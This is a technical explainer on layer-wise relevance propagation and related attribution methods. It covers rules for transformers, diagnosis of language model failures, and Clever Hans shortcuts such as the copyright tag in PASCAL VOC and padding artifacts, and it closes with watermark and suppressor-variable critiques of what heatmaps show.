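Achtibat and colleagues handle normalisation with a Taylor expansion around zero, which passes relevance through the division by the standard deviation unchanged. An expansion at the actual input would leave nearly all the relevance in the constant term. Ali and colleagues had already arrived at the same rule in 2022 by treating the standard deviation as a constant. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned weights are linear steps, so the epsilon rule covers them.

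Ali and colleagues' method, CP-LRP, also treats the attention weights as constants. In the example, the values would receive the whole 2.5 and the scores nothing. This conserves relevance but assigns none to the queries and keys, which determine where the information comes from.

### How the rules compare

Achtibat and colleagues ran perturbation tests twice, once removing the most relevant tokens first and once removing the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves. For question answering, they counted how often the most relevant token was inside the correct answer in the text. Higher scores are better on both measures.

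| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, photographs | Area | 6.19 | 2.53 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | Area | 2.50 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia | Area | 10.93 | 7.85 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question answering | Share in answer | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering | Share in answer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

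The attention rules explain little of AttnLRP's lead on photographs. AttnLRP used the gamma rule in the vision transformer's linear layers, and CP-LRP scored 6.06 when it used that rule too. The language results are better evidence of the attention rules' effect, because AttnLRP used the epsilon rule throughout those tests. The gap is widest on Mixtral, which has additional softmax steps that route each token to specialised parts of the network.

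The question-answering measure assumes that a model relies only on the words of the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not entirely accurate.

The rules also assign relevance to neurons inside the network, which one experiment used to change a model's output. The small language model Phi-1.5 completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a relevant neuron that responds to text about cold. The researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another that had been relevant to a sentence about sweets. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. This is a single chosen example with two changes made at once, but it shows that the neurons affect the output roughly as their relevance suggested.

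### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers, including AttnLRP, assign no relevance to this information.

In some models, the first layer adds a position vector to each token's vector. The epsilon rule for addition can divide the relevance between the two vectors. If a number in the token's vector is 3 and the matching number in the position vector is 1, the position vector gets a quarter of the relevance. Leaving that quarter out of the total at the input breaks conservation.

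Many newer models, including LLaMA, instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles that depend on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues collect relevance for these rotations separately in each layer, taking half from the queries and half from the keys. They add up the positive parts over all layers and combine them with the positive relevance of the token itself. The result is still one number per token, but it now includes the effect of the token's position.

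On LLaMA 2 7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the new method cut the error in a perturbation test by 14.5%, from 7.629 with AttnLRP to 6.521. Using relevance for positions alone gave an error of 6.792. On LLaMA 3 8B, without fine-tuning, the reduction was about 7.7% for multiple-choice questions and 3% for next-word prediction. The paper's text reports a 51.41% improvement for Tiny-LLaMA, but this figure belongs to the version that uses positions alone. The full method improved the result by about 39%, from 8.065 to 4.915. On a second version of the test, it did slightly worse than AttnLRP, with 4.082 against 4.030.

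The results for image models were mixed. Predictions held up better when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, by an average of 3.97 points across three model sizes. When they removed the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the positions themselves. When Bakish and colleagues left out the step that collects positive contributions layer by layer, the method fell behind AttnLRP on three of four measures on LLaMA 2. Discarding negative relevance also makes the method less useful for finding faults, because the final heatmap can't show evidence against a prediction.

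### Rules for single operations

AttnLRP's software needs a specially adapted copy of each kind of model, so every new design requires more programming. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this. To compute gradients, neural network libraries record every calculation in a computation graph, whose nodes are operations such as addition or matrix multiplication. New designs mostly rearrange the same operations. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 of them and applies these rules backwards through the graph, whatever the model.

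The graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. The gradient of a sum is 1 for both terms, so the library doesn't keep the terms, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. The example rule for addition uses absolute values, so terms of 3 and −1 receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. When the terms are missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that stored a usable value. It recomputes the missing terms from that value, then sends the delayed relevance down the path it has already covered.

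DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes (99.92%) in the graphs of 15 models for language, images and sound, including Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. This shows that the software can run on these models, but not that its heatmaps are right. Their accuracy was tested on only four models.

On the image network VGG16, DynamicLRP's area between the perturbation curves was 1.77, against 1.69 for the LRP library Zennit. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, which is unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP's rules to imitate AttnLRP's. DynamicLRP processed 9.74 images per second to AttnLRP's 6.02, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which image dataset was used with each network, so these figures should be read with some caution. In question answering,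 the token DynamicLRP rated most relevant was in the correct answer in 93.70% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on different models, so these results can't be used to rank the two methods.

### Why a model chose the wrong token

Someone debugging a language model usually wants to know why it wrote a wrong token instead of a correct one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the correct token's score from the wrong token's score and propagate the difference backwards with AttnLRP. Explaining the wrong token's score alone is not much help, because much of the text may raise both scores. Taking the difference cancels out whatever supports both tokens equally. Positive relevance marks text that favoured the wrong token, and negative relevance marks text that favoured the correct one.

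They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Model size | Failures | Share analysed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with tools | 4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

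The shares are low because the selection was strict. Four large language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would lead the model to a correct answer, and kept the case only if the wrong token's score exceeded the replacement's by more than 1. On IFEval and GAIA2, they excluded about two thirds of the failures because no single replacement token corrected the answer.

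Among the remaining cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone showed a recognisable cause more often than not. For example, one task was to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The 0.6B model wrote a comma, and its heatmap had no negative relevance on the word "commas" in the instruction, while the 4B model's heatmap did have negative relevance there. In the most common pattern on all four benchmarks, as here, a word that should have counted against the mistake received too little relevance. In other cases irrelevant text received too much, such as a fragment of code that led the 0.6B model to begin a loop with the wrong number.

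The researchers analysed only about a fifth of the failures on these three benchmarks, so a majority of those analysed is roughly a tenth to a fifth of all failures. The others may have no single token at which the answer went wrong.

When the heatmap did not explain a failure, Tan and colleagues traced how relevance moved between tokens from layer to layer. This explained some more failures, but a substantial part of those on MATH remained unexplained. In one of these, the model had to give the next digit of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and chose 0 instead of 1. The heatmap can show that the digits of the problem mattered, but not how the network miscalculated the power. Tan and colleagues think that finding this out would require tracing individual neurons, because their method adds up the relevance of all the numbers in a token's vector.

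People also had to decide what counted as a recognisable cause. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on whether a heatmap was informative in 71.4% of cases on IFEval, 50.0% on MATH and 47.4% on EvalPlus. After the discussion, they agreed on 88.2% of 34 EvalPlus cases. The annotators knew the right answer, which makes it easy to find a neglected word in hindsight.

A masking test is less open to this objection. For 60 failures, the researchers masked the most relevant tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient, which failed in 3.3% of cases. So the heatmaps do find words that the mistake depends on. The comparison doesn't include random masking, though, and a model that no longer prefers one wrong token may still predict another.

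Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the prompts that the 0.6B model had failed. The larger models mostly preferred the correct token, and the instructions in the prompt now had negative relevance. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But part of the change follows from arithmetic, because relevance adds up at least roughly to the difference in scores and so tends to become negative when that difference does. Relevance also became more negative in the rest of the request and in the answer so far, so the change wasn't specific to the instructions.

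They suggest using relevance during training to pick out the tokens in a bad answer to penalise most, but they haven't tried it. Neither they nor the papers on AttnLRP, positional LRP and DynamicLRP report a case in which someone changed a language model's training data because of relevance computed on text.

### Shifting relevance while a model runs

Researchers can also use relevance to change a model's answers without any training. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applies it to models that answer questions about pictures or sound. These models sometimes hallucinate, describing objects or sounds that aren't there. Using AttnLRP, Allouche and Keshet found that the question's text received most of the relevance, and that this imbalance tended to be greater when the answer was wrong.

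Their method, LIME, tries to correct the imbalance before the model produces each token. It computes the relevance of every input token and then adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers to move relevance from the text to the picture or sound. A penalty keeps the probabilities for the next token close to the original ones. After seven small adjustments the model produces its token, and LIME discards the adjustments and starts again. The model's weights never change. (This LIME has nothing to do with an older explanation method of the same name.)

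On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, LIME raised the average accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.83% to 87.89%. The best of five competing methods reached 87.00%, so most of the improvement can be achieved without relevance. In the model's written descriptions, the share of sentences that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 52% to 42.7%. The descriptions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, with recall dropping from 75.2% to 72%, so some of the reduction may come from less detailed descriptions. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share fell from 25.6% to 21.2% while recall rose slightly.

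The accuracy of Qwen2-Audio-7B on yes-or-no questions about audio rose from 56.19% to 63.36% when the questions named randomly chosen sounds. When they named sounds that often occur with the ones actually present, it rose only from 50.13% to 53.1%, still little better than chance.

Allouche and Keshet also found that LIME raised the picture's share of the relevance in LLaVA from 0.10 to 0.17, as expected, since LIME optimises for this. The part of the picture's relevance inside the correct region also rose, from 0.27 to 0.351, which is more interesting because LIME has no information about where the object is. They argue that because LRP conserves relevance, LIME can only redistribute it. This isn't strictly true of AttnLRP, whose softmax rule lets some relevance disappear, so changing the keys can also change the total. The improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on that argument, but it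 requires more computation, because LIME has to differentiate the relevance calculation itself several times for every token it produces.

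## Horses, aeroplanes and a flawed image benchmark

The best-known fault that LRP has exposed is in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that research groups used for years to compare their image classifiers. The 2007 edition has 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and sofas, and one photograph may show several of them. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues used heatmaps to compare two classifiers on this benchmark in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016). One classifier recognised some of the horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

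### Two classifiers with almost the same score

One classifier was a deep network that had already learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The researchers fine-tuned it by continuing its training on PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that is not a deep network. It describes the edges in many small overlapping patches of a photograph, records how these descriptions differ from 256 typical ones, and multiplies the resulting numbers by weights to get a score. Only these weights come from training on labelled photographs. The classifier does this for the whole picture, three strips of it and four quarters, so the same pattern can count differently depending on where it appears.

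LRP also works on this kind of model, because the score is again a sum of contributions. The epsilon rule divides the relevance among the patches, and LRP then spreads each patch's share evenly over its pixels, so these heatmaps are coarser than a network's. In a perturbation test, they did better than a random ordering of the regions.

The usual measure on this benchmark is average precision, which reflects how well a classifier ranks photographs of horses above the others. The classifier ranks all the test photographs by their horse score. At each photograph that contains a horse, the evaluator computes the share of horse photographs among those ranked so far, and average precision is roughly the average of these shares. If there were only two horse photographs, ranked first and third, the shares would be 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision would be about 83%.

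Over all 20 classes, the network averaged 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99%. On sheep, the network led by 74.04% to 49.58%, but on horses the two were almost level, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Judging by these figures alone, the older model seemed to have learned to recognise horses about as well as the network.

### The tag in the corner

In the heatmaps for one horse photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had similar tags at the bottom or bottom left, and all of these came from the same horse-themed website. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, although the benchmark had been in use for almost a decade.

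The researchers checked this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's prediction and heatmap hardly changed. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) also tested the effect of adding the tag. They placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse, but it did detect a horse after they pasted the copyright tag into the same picture.

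These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps, especially as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues dispute in *Feature salience* (2026) that relevance on a watermark shows what a model has learned. But the edits cover only a few pictures, and the meadow may have helped, since horses often stand on grass. Across all the horse photographs in the test set, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without one. The tag made little difference for the network, so the tagged photographs weren't simply easier to classify.

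The Fisher vector classifier is a Clever Hans predictor, but the tag explains only part of its score. If it had recognised only the fifth of horse photographs that carry the tag and ranked the rest at random, its average precision would have been far below 80%, so it must have used other evidence for most horses. The 2019 paper says the classifier relies mainly on the tag, which is fair for the tagged photographs but not for the whole class.

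### Which model made the mistake

In both papers, the model that relied on the tag was the Fisher vector classifier, though people often retell this case as a deep network's mistake. Fraunhofer HHI's own summary makes this misreading easy because it mentions only a "state-of-the-art machine learning model".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Because the Fisher vector classifier treats each strip and quarter separately, it can easily pick up a pattern that always appears in the same corner. Its training set was also small and not very varied. The network had already learned to recognise similar animals from ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), so it was less likely to rely on a shortcut.

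Another possible reason is that the network had fewer chances to learn the tag. The Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, but the researchers fine-tuned the network on the 2012 edition, and neither paper gives the number of tagged photographs in that edition.

Deep networks may still rely on the tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained another deep network, VGG16, on the 2007 edition, and its heatmaps showed relevance on the tag. They switched off neurons at random to get many slightly different versions of the network, and computed a heatmap for each. The tag had positive relevance even at the 5th percentile, or in about 95% of the versions. They show this for two photographs and report no test in which they removed or pasted in a tag, so the evidence is weaker than for the Fisher vector classifier.

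### Boats, water and relevance outside the box

A copyright tag plainly has nothing to do with horses, but backgrounds are harder to judge. To measure how much a classifier uses them, the 2016 paper introduced the outside-inside relevance ratio. PASCAL VOC comes with a bounding box for each object, a rectangle that fits tightly around it. The ratio divides the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it:

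μ = (Σ_{q outside} R_q / |P_out|) / (Σ_{p inside} R_p / |P_in|)

Here |P_out| and |P_in| are the numbers of pixels outside and inside the box. (The 2019 version counts only pixels with positive relevance.) Suppose every pixel in a 100-pixel image has positive relevance. The box covers 20 pixels with a total relevance of 10, or 0.5 per pixel, and the other 80 pixels have a total of 20, or 0.25 per pixel. The ratio is 0.5, although two thirds of the relevance lies outside the box. A model can therefore have a ratio well below 1 and still rely heavily on the background.

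The table gives the results for six classes, with average precision in percent.

| Class | Precision, Fisher vector | Precision, network | Ratio, Fisher vector | Ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Chair | 51.92 | 51.04 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
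| Car | 80.96 | 86.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Boats were the only class with a ratio above 1. The Fisher vector classifier recognised them mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. Boats below the horizon often had negative relevance because they covered some of the water. A person standing in front of the water did too, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs.

On a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector classifier had strong evidence against a boat and predicted an aeroplane. The network's heatmap still showed positive relevance on the outline of the wreck. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse than the network on boats out of water. That seems likely, but the wreck is a single example, and they didn't measure accuracy on a set of such photographs.

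For chairs, the network had a higher ratio than the Fisher vector classifier, meaning it relied more on background. Its ratios for sofas and dining tables were also high. These objects often appear together in cluttered rooms, so a sofa can serve as evidence for a chair.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee good recognition either. On sheep, most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was inside the box, on the texture of the wool. The network's relevance followed the animal's outline, and its average precision was almost 25 points higher.

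The ratio would not have exposed the copyright tag. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses had an unremarkable ratio of 0.40, and seven classes had higher ones. The ratio is an average over all the horse photographs, most of which have no tag, and relevance on a tag counts the same as relevance on a meadow. It is also only approximate, because the box around a slanting aeroplane includes a good deal of sky.

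### Sorting heatmaps by strategy

Someone found the tag by looking at the right heatmap, which is not a dependable method for thousands of photographs. People also tend to look for the faults they expect. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can look at a few from each. It works in six steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of one class, always for the score of that class.
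2. Lay a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each heatmap and add up the relevance in each cell. Every heatmap is now a list of 400 numbers, whatever the shape of the photograph.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it, its nearest neighbours. Their number is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, so a few hundred photographs need only a handful of neighbours each.
4. Write the links as a matrix called the graph Laplacian and compute its eigenvalues.
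5. Put the eigenvalues in order, smallest first, and look for a gap, a sudden jump from one to the next. The number of eigenvalues before the gap is the likely number of groups.
6. Assign the heatmaps to groups with a standard clustering algorithm and inspect examples from each group.

The Laplacian is L = D − W. The matrix W has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. To see why its eigenvalues reveal groups, give each heatmap i some number x_i. Then:

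xᵀLx = Σ (x_i − x_j)², summed over all linked pairs

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. Heatmaps connected through a chain of links must therefore all share one number, but groups with no links between them can have different numbers. Each of these groups adds one eigenvalue of zero, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups.

If six heatmaps form two groups of three, with every heatmap linked to the other two in its group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one zero remains, but the large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for a gap instead of counting zeros because groups of real heatmaps are rarely completely separate.

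Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian to compare classes with different numbers of photographs. They ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, because a low value suggests well-separated groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells gave similar results.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps fell into four groups, each with a different strategy:

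- recognising a horse, usually with its rider
- recognising the copyright tag in a portrait-format photograph
- recognising wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- recognising the copyright tag in a landscape-format photograph

The researchers also ran the analysis on the horse photographs and on the network's heatmaps for them, and each time found only one group. The four groups therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs rather than obvious differences between them.

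The tag probably produced two groups because the square grid squeezes portrait and landscape photographs differently, so the tag covers different cells. SpRAy compares only where the relevance lies, not what the photograph shows there, so an artifact that appeared in a different place each time might not form a group.

The hurdles show why it helps to sort heatmaps as well as scores, which alone might suggest that both classifiers relied on hurdles. Both seemed to do better on photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier had relevance on the hurdles. The network's relevance was on the jumping horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that view may be easy for the network to classify. The researchers didn't test this explanation by editing out hurdles, so it still depends on the heatmaps.

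### Aeroplanes and padded borders

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the copyright tag when they developed SpRAy, so finding it again was a check on the method. The fault they found in the deep network was new to them, as they had missed it when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

Nothing in the earlier results pointed to a problem with aeroplanes. The network had an average precision of 88.08% on them and a ratio of 0.09, the lowest of any class for either model. But there were several unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for its aeroplane heatmaps. One small group of heatmaps showed strong relevance along the top and bottom borders of the picture.

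The cause was the preprocessing. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels, filled the rest of the square by repeating the photograph's edge pixels, and then cut out a slightly smaller square. This padding adds strips at the top and bottom of a landscape photograph. If the photograph shows an aeroplane in a clear sky, the strips are plain blue. The network had learned to treat smooth strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

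To test this, the researchers made the test photographs square in five other ways, without retraining the network. They mirrored each picture at its edges, cropped it to the largest central square, or padded it with sky blue, a single random colour or random noise.

On aeroplane photographs, all five alternatives lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping did and much less than a random colour. In two examples, sky blue raised the score slightly. Noise also removed the relevance at the borders but hardly changed it in the middle of the picture.

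A lower score alone would not prove much, because noise makes a picture unlike anything in the training data, as in the perturbation test, and cropping can cut off part of the aeroplane. The photographs without aeroplanes are better evidence. Padding them with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The fact that edited pictures look unusual doesn't explain why adding plain strips raised the score.

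The position of the strips mattered too. Plain padding affected the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which have strips at the top and bottom, more than the roughly 900 portrait photographs, which have them at the sides. This agrees with the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a camera aimed at the sky usually leaves out rooftops and other objects near the ground, so the top and bottom edges of aeroplane photographs are often empty.

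They report changes in the average score, not how many photographs changed class. They warn that a camera system using this network to watch the sky might produce many false alarms. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The low ratio also suggests that the network mostly recognised aeroplanes by the aeroplanes themselves.

### What to change in the preprocessing

Padding can create an artifact in photographs that had none, and measuring accuracy on test photographs padded the same way won't reveal it. A simple check is to run the trained network on the same test photographs with a different kind of padding and compare the scores.

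The network needs retraining on pictures without the misleading pattern. Changing the padding only when the network is in use would leave it treating smooth strips as evidence for aeroplanes, so its scores for real aeroplanes would fall, as they did in the test. Using several kinds of padding at random during training should help, because no kind would then be associated with a particular class. A single fixed colour is less certain to work, because the position of the strips would still depend on whether the photograph was portrait or landscape, which may also be related to the class.

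Another option is to avoid padding. Bykov and colleagues scaled the shorter side of each training photograph to 224 pixels and cropped the longer side at random. This adds no artificial strips, but it can cut off part of an object. It also doesn't remove artifacts in the photographs themselves, such as the copyright tag, which still received relevance in their network.

The tag is a reason to change the training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues recommend choosing another model or extending the dataset so that the tag can no longer support the decision. One way would be to add the tag to photographs without horses. Neither the 2016 nor the 2019 paper reports a retrained model, so these cases show how to find and confirm a fault but not how well a repair works.

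### What a person still has to judge

The 2019 paper calls SpRAy semi-automated, but also claims that it summarised the horse strategies "without any human interaction". The software formed the groups by itself, but a person had to look at them to see that two were about a copyright tag and one about hurdles.

Someone also has to decide which strategies are acceptable. Relying on the tag is clearly a fault. Water is a reasonable clue for sorting holiday photographs, but a poor one for finding wrecks on a beach. A separate group may not indicate a fault. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of a network playing the video game Breakout, the groups matched phases of sensible play. In the early phase the wall of bricks was mostly intact, and in the final phase the network had tunnelled through the wall and sent the ball above it.

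SpRAy can miss faults too. The Fisher vector classifier reacted strongly to plain backgrounds in the top left of aeroplane photographs, but SpRAy's eigenvalues gave little sign of this. The researchers noticed it on a two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together. An artifact present in every photograph of a class could be even harder to find, because all the heatmaps might then form one large group with no gap. Inspecting examples from the largest group, as well as from the small, unusual ones, is therefore worthwhile.

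Fraunhofer HHI reports similar finds in larger collections, including ImageNet, which have far more groups to look through. For each suspicious group, someone has to work out what the heatmaps have in common, then edit some of the pictures to check whether that feature affects the score.

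## Watermarked cats and dogs, a test of what heatmaps show

Heatmaps of the horse photographs had shown relevance on the copyright tag, but nobody had measured how much relevance such a mark gets when it doesn't help a model predict the class. Clark and colleagues measured this in a preprint of February 2026. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images: one with a watermark that gave a clue to the class, one with a watermark that gave no clue, and one with no watermark.

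### Three versions of the same photographs

Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and added a pale, translucent logo with text across the top of some of them. The logo covers 1,983 pixels, about 12% of the picture. In the confounded version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the logo. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it, and in the last version none do. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version.

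They measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
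| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had clearly learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it became equally common on cats and dogs. It fell less on photographs without watermarks, probably because the missing logo lowers every photograph's dog score and leaves much of the ranking intact. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets, so they had learned to handle the watermark without using it as a clue.

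### Where the relevance went

Clark and colleagues then gave all the networks the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and computed heatmaps with the epsilon rule, the alpha-beta rule and three other attribution methods. They ignored the sign of the relevance and divided its average over the logo's pixels by its average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the logo's pixels have the same average relevance as the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means the logo, which covers 12% of the picture, holds about 24% of the total relevance.

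These are the ratios for the two LRP rules, averaged over cats and dogs:

| Trained on | Epsilon, watermark | Epsilon, no watermark | Alpha-beta, watermark | Alpha-beta, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| No watermarks | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The heatmaps gave the watermark roughly twice the average importance whether or not it had been a clue in training, and they gave it the most in networks trained on images without it. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave 1.7 with the watermark and 1.1 without. Placing the watermark at random positions changed these results little.

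Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each influence explained. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 67% for the epsilon rule and 54% for the alpha-beta rule. Whether the training had been confounded or balanced explained only 3% for either rule. They conclude that heatmaps mainly highlight salient structures in the test picture, meaning bright or sharply contrasting ones, and reflect little of what the network has learned.

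The 67% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a perfect attribution method would also give the watermark's area more relevance when the watermark is there, at least in a network that relies on it. The comparison between confounded and balanced training is a better test, but the 3% understates the difference. It pools photographs with and without the watermark, and the two kinds of network hardly differ on those without it. Clark and colleagues don't report the figure for watermarked photographs alone, but their means and standard errors imply about 15% for the epsilon rule and 19% for the alpha-beta rule. The heatmaps therefore contain some trace of the shortcut, but it is far too faint for anyone to recognise in a single heatmap, and it doesn't explain why the networks trained without watermarks had the highest ratios.

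### Suppressor variables

A model can predict better by using an input that is unrelated to the answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which a model has to recover a signal s from two inputs. The first is s + d, where d is a disturbance, and the second is d alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives exactly s, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second input is called a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the signal, but the model can't remove the disturbance from the first input without it.

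If s is 1 and d is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the score is 1. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 4 and −3, so the suppressor looks almost as important as the input that contains the signal. The sign of its relevance doesn't identify it as the suppressor either. If d is −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and the suppressor has a relevance of 3, which is more than the score.

The problem is general for linear models. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), earlier work proved that LRP and deep Taylor decomposition scores reduce to the model's weights in such models, so both methods assign relevance to suppressors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built test data with known correct explanations. One of those colleagues, Klaus-Robert Müller, also co-wrote the first paper on LRP.

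A translucent watermark can work in the same way. Where it covers a dog's ear, each pixel mixes ear and logo. A network could use the part of the logo over a plain wall to work out how much the logo brightens the picture, then subtract that amount from the ear. Clark and colleagues point out that such a network has no fault to correct, and that forcing it to ignore the watermark might make it less accurate. The heatmap alone isn't enough to tell this network from one that treats the logo as a sign of a dog.

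Relevance on a suppressor correctly describes the network, which does use that input. It is wrong only if the reader takes it to mean that the input is informative about the class. Clark and colleagues are among those who want attribution methods to highlight only inputs that have a statistical association with the class. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that this requirement would exclude suppressors, but objects that judging each input separately misses information that exists only in combinations of inputs. For example, if the class depends on whether two switches are in the same position, neither switch is informative by itself, but a correct model needs both.

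Suppression doesn't explain the watermark results. It would give the balanced networks higher ratios than the networks trained without watermarks, but the balanced networks' ratios were lower.

### Reversed colours and changed lightness

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pictures but reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The confounded networks learned the shortcut as before, with an AUROC of 0.92 that dropped to 0.78 on balanced data. But the epsilon rule now assigned *less* importance to the logo's area with the watermark than without it, even in the confounded networks, while the alpha-beta rule still assigned more.

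For the epsilon rule, this is largely the same problem as the blank paper around the handwritten 4. A pixel coded near zero gets hardly any relevance, and the pale logo moves pixels towards 1 on one scale and towards 0 on the other. The zᴮ-rule avoids this, because it gives the same heatmap on either scale if the two networks compute the same function of the picture. Clark and colleagues describe no such pixel rule among their settings. The experiment therefore exposes an avoidable defect of the epsilon rule at the pixels, but it doesn't show how a better choice of rules would have done.

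In another experiment, they changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data.

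With both LRP rules, the lightness channel's share of the importance was larger for brighter test pictures and smaller for darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Dark and bright pictures had been equally common, so darkness was as good a clue to an animal as brightness was to a vehicle. A method that measured reliance on the clue should have given the channel the same share in both cases. The difference was somewhat larger for the confounded networks, especially under the alpha-beta rule, so training had some effect here too.

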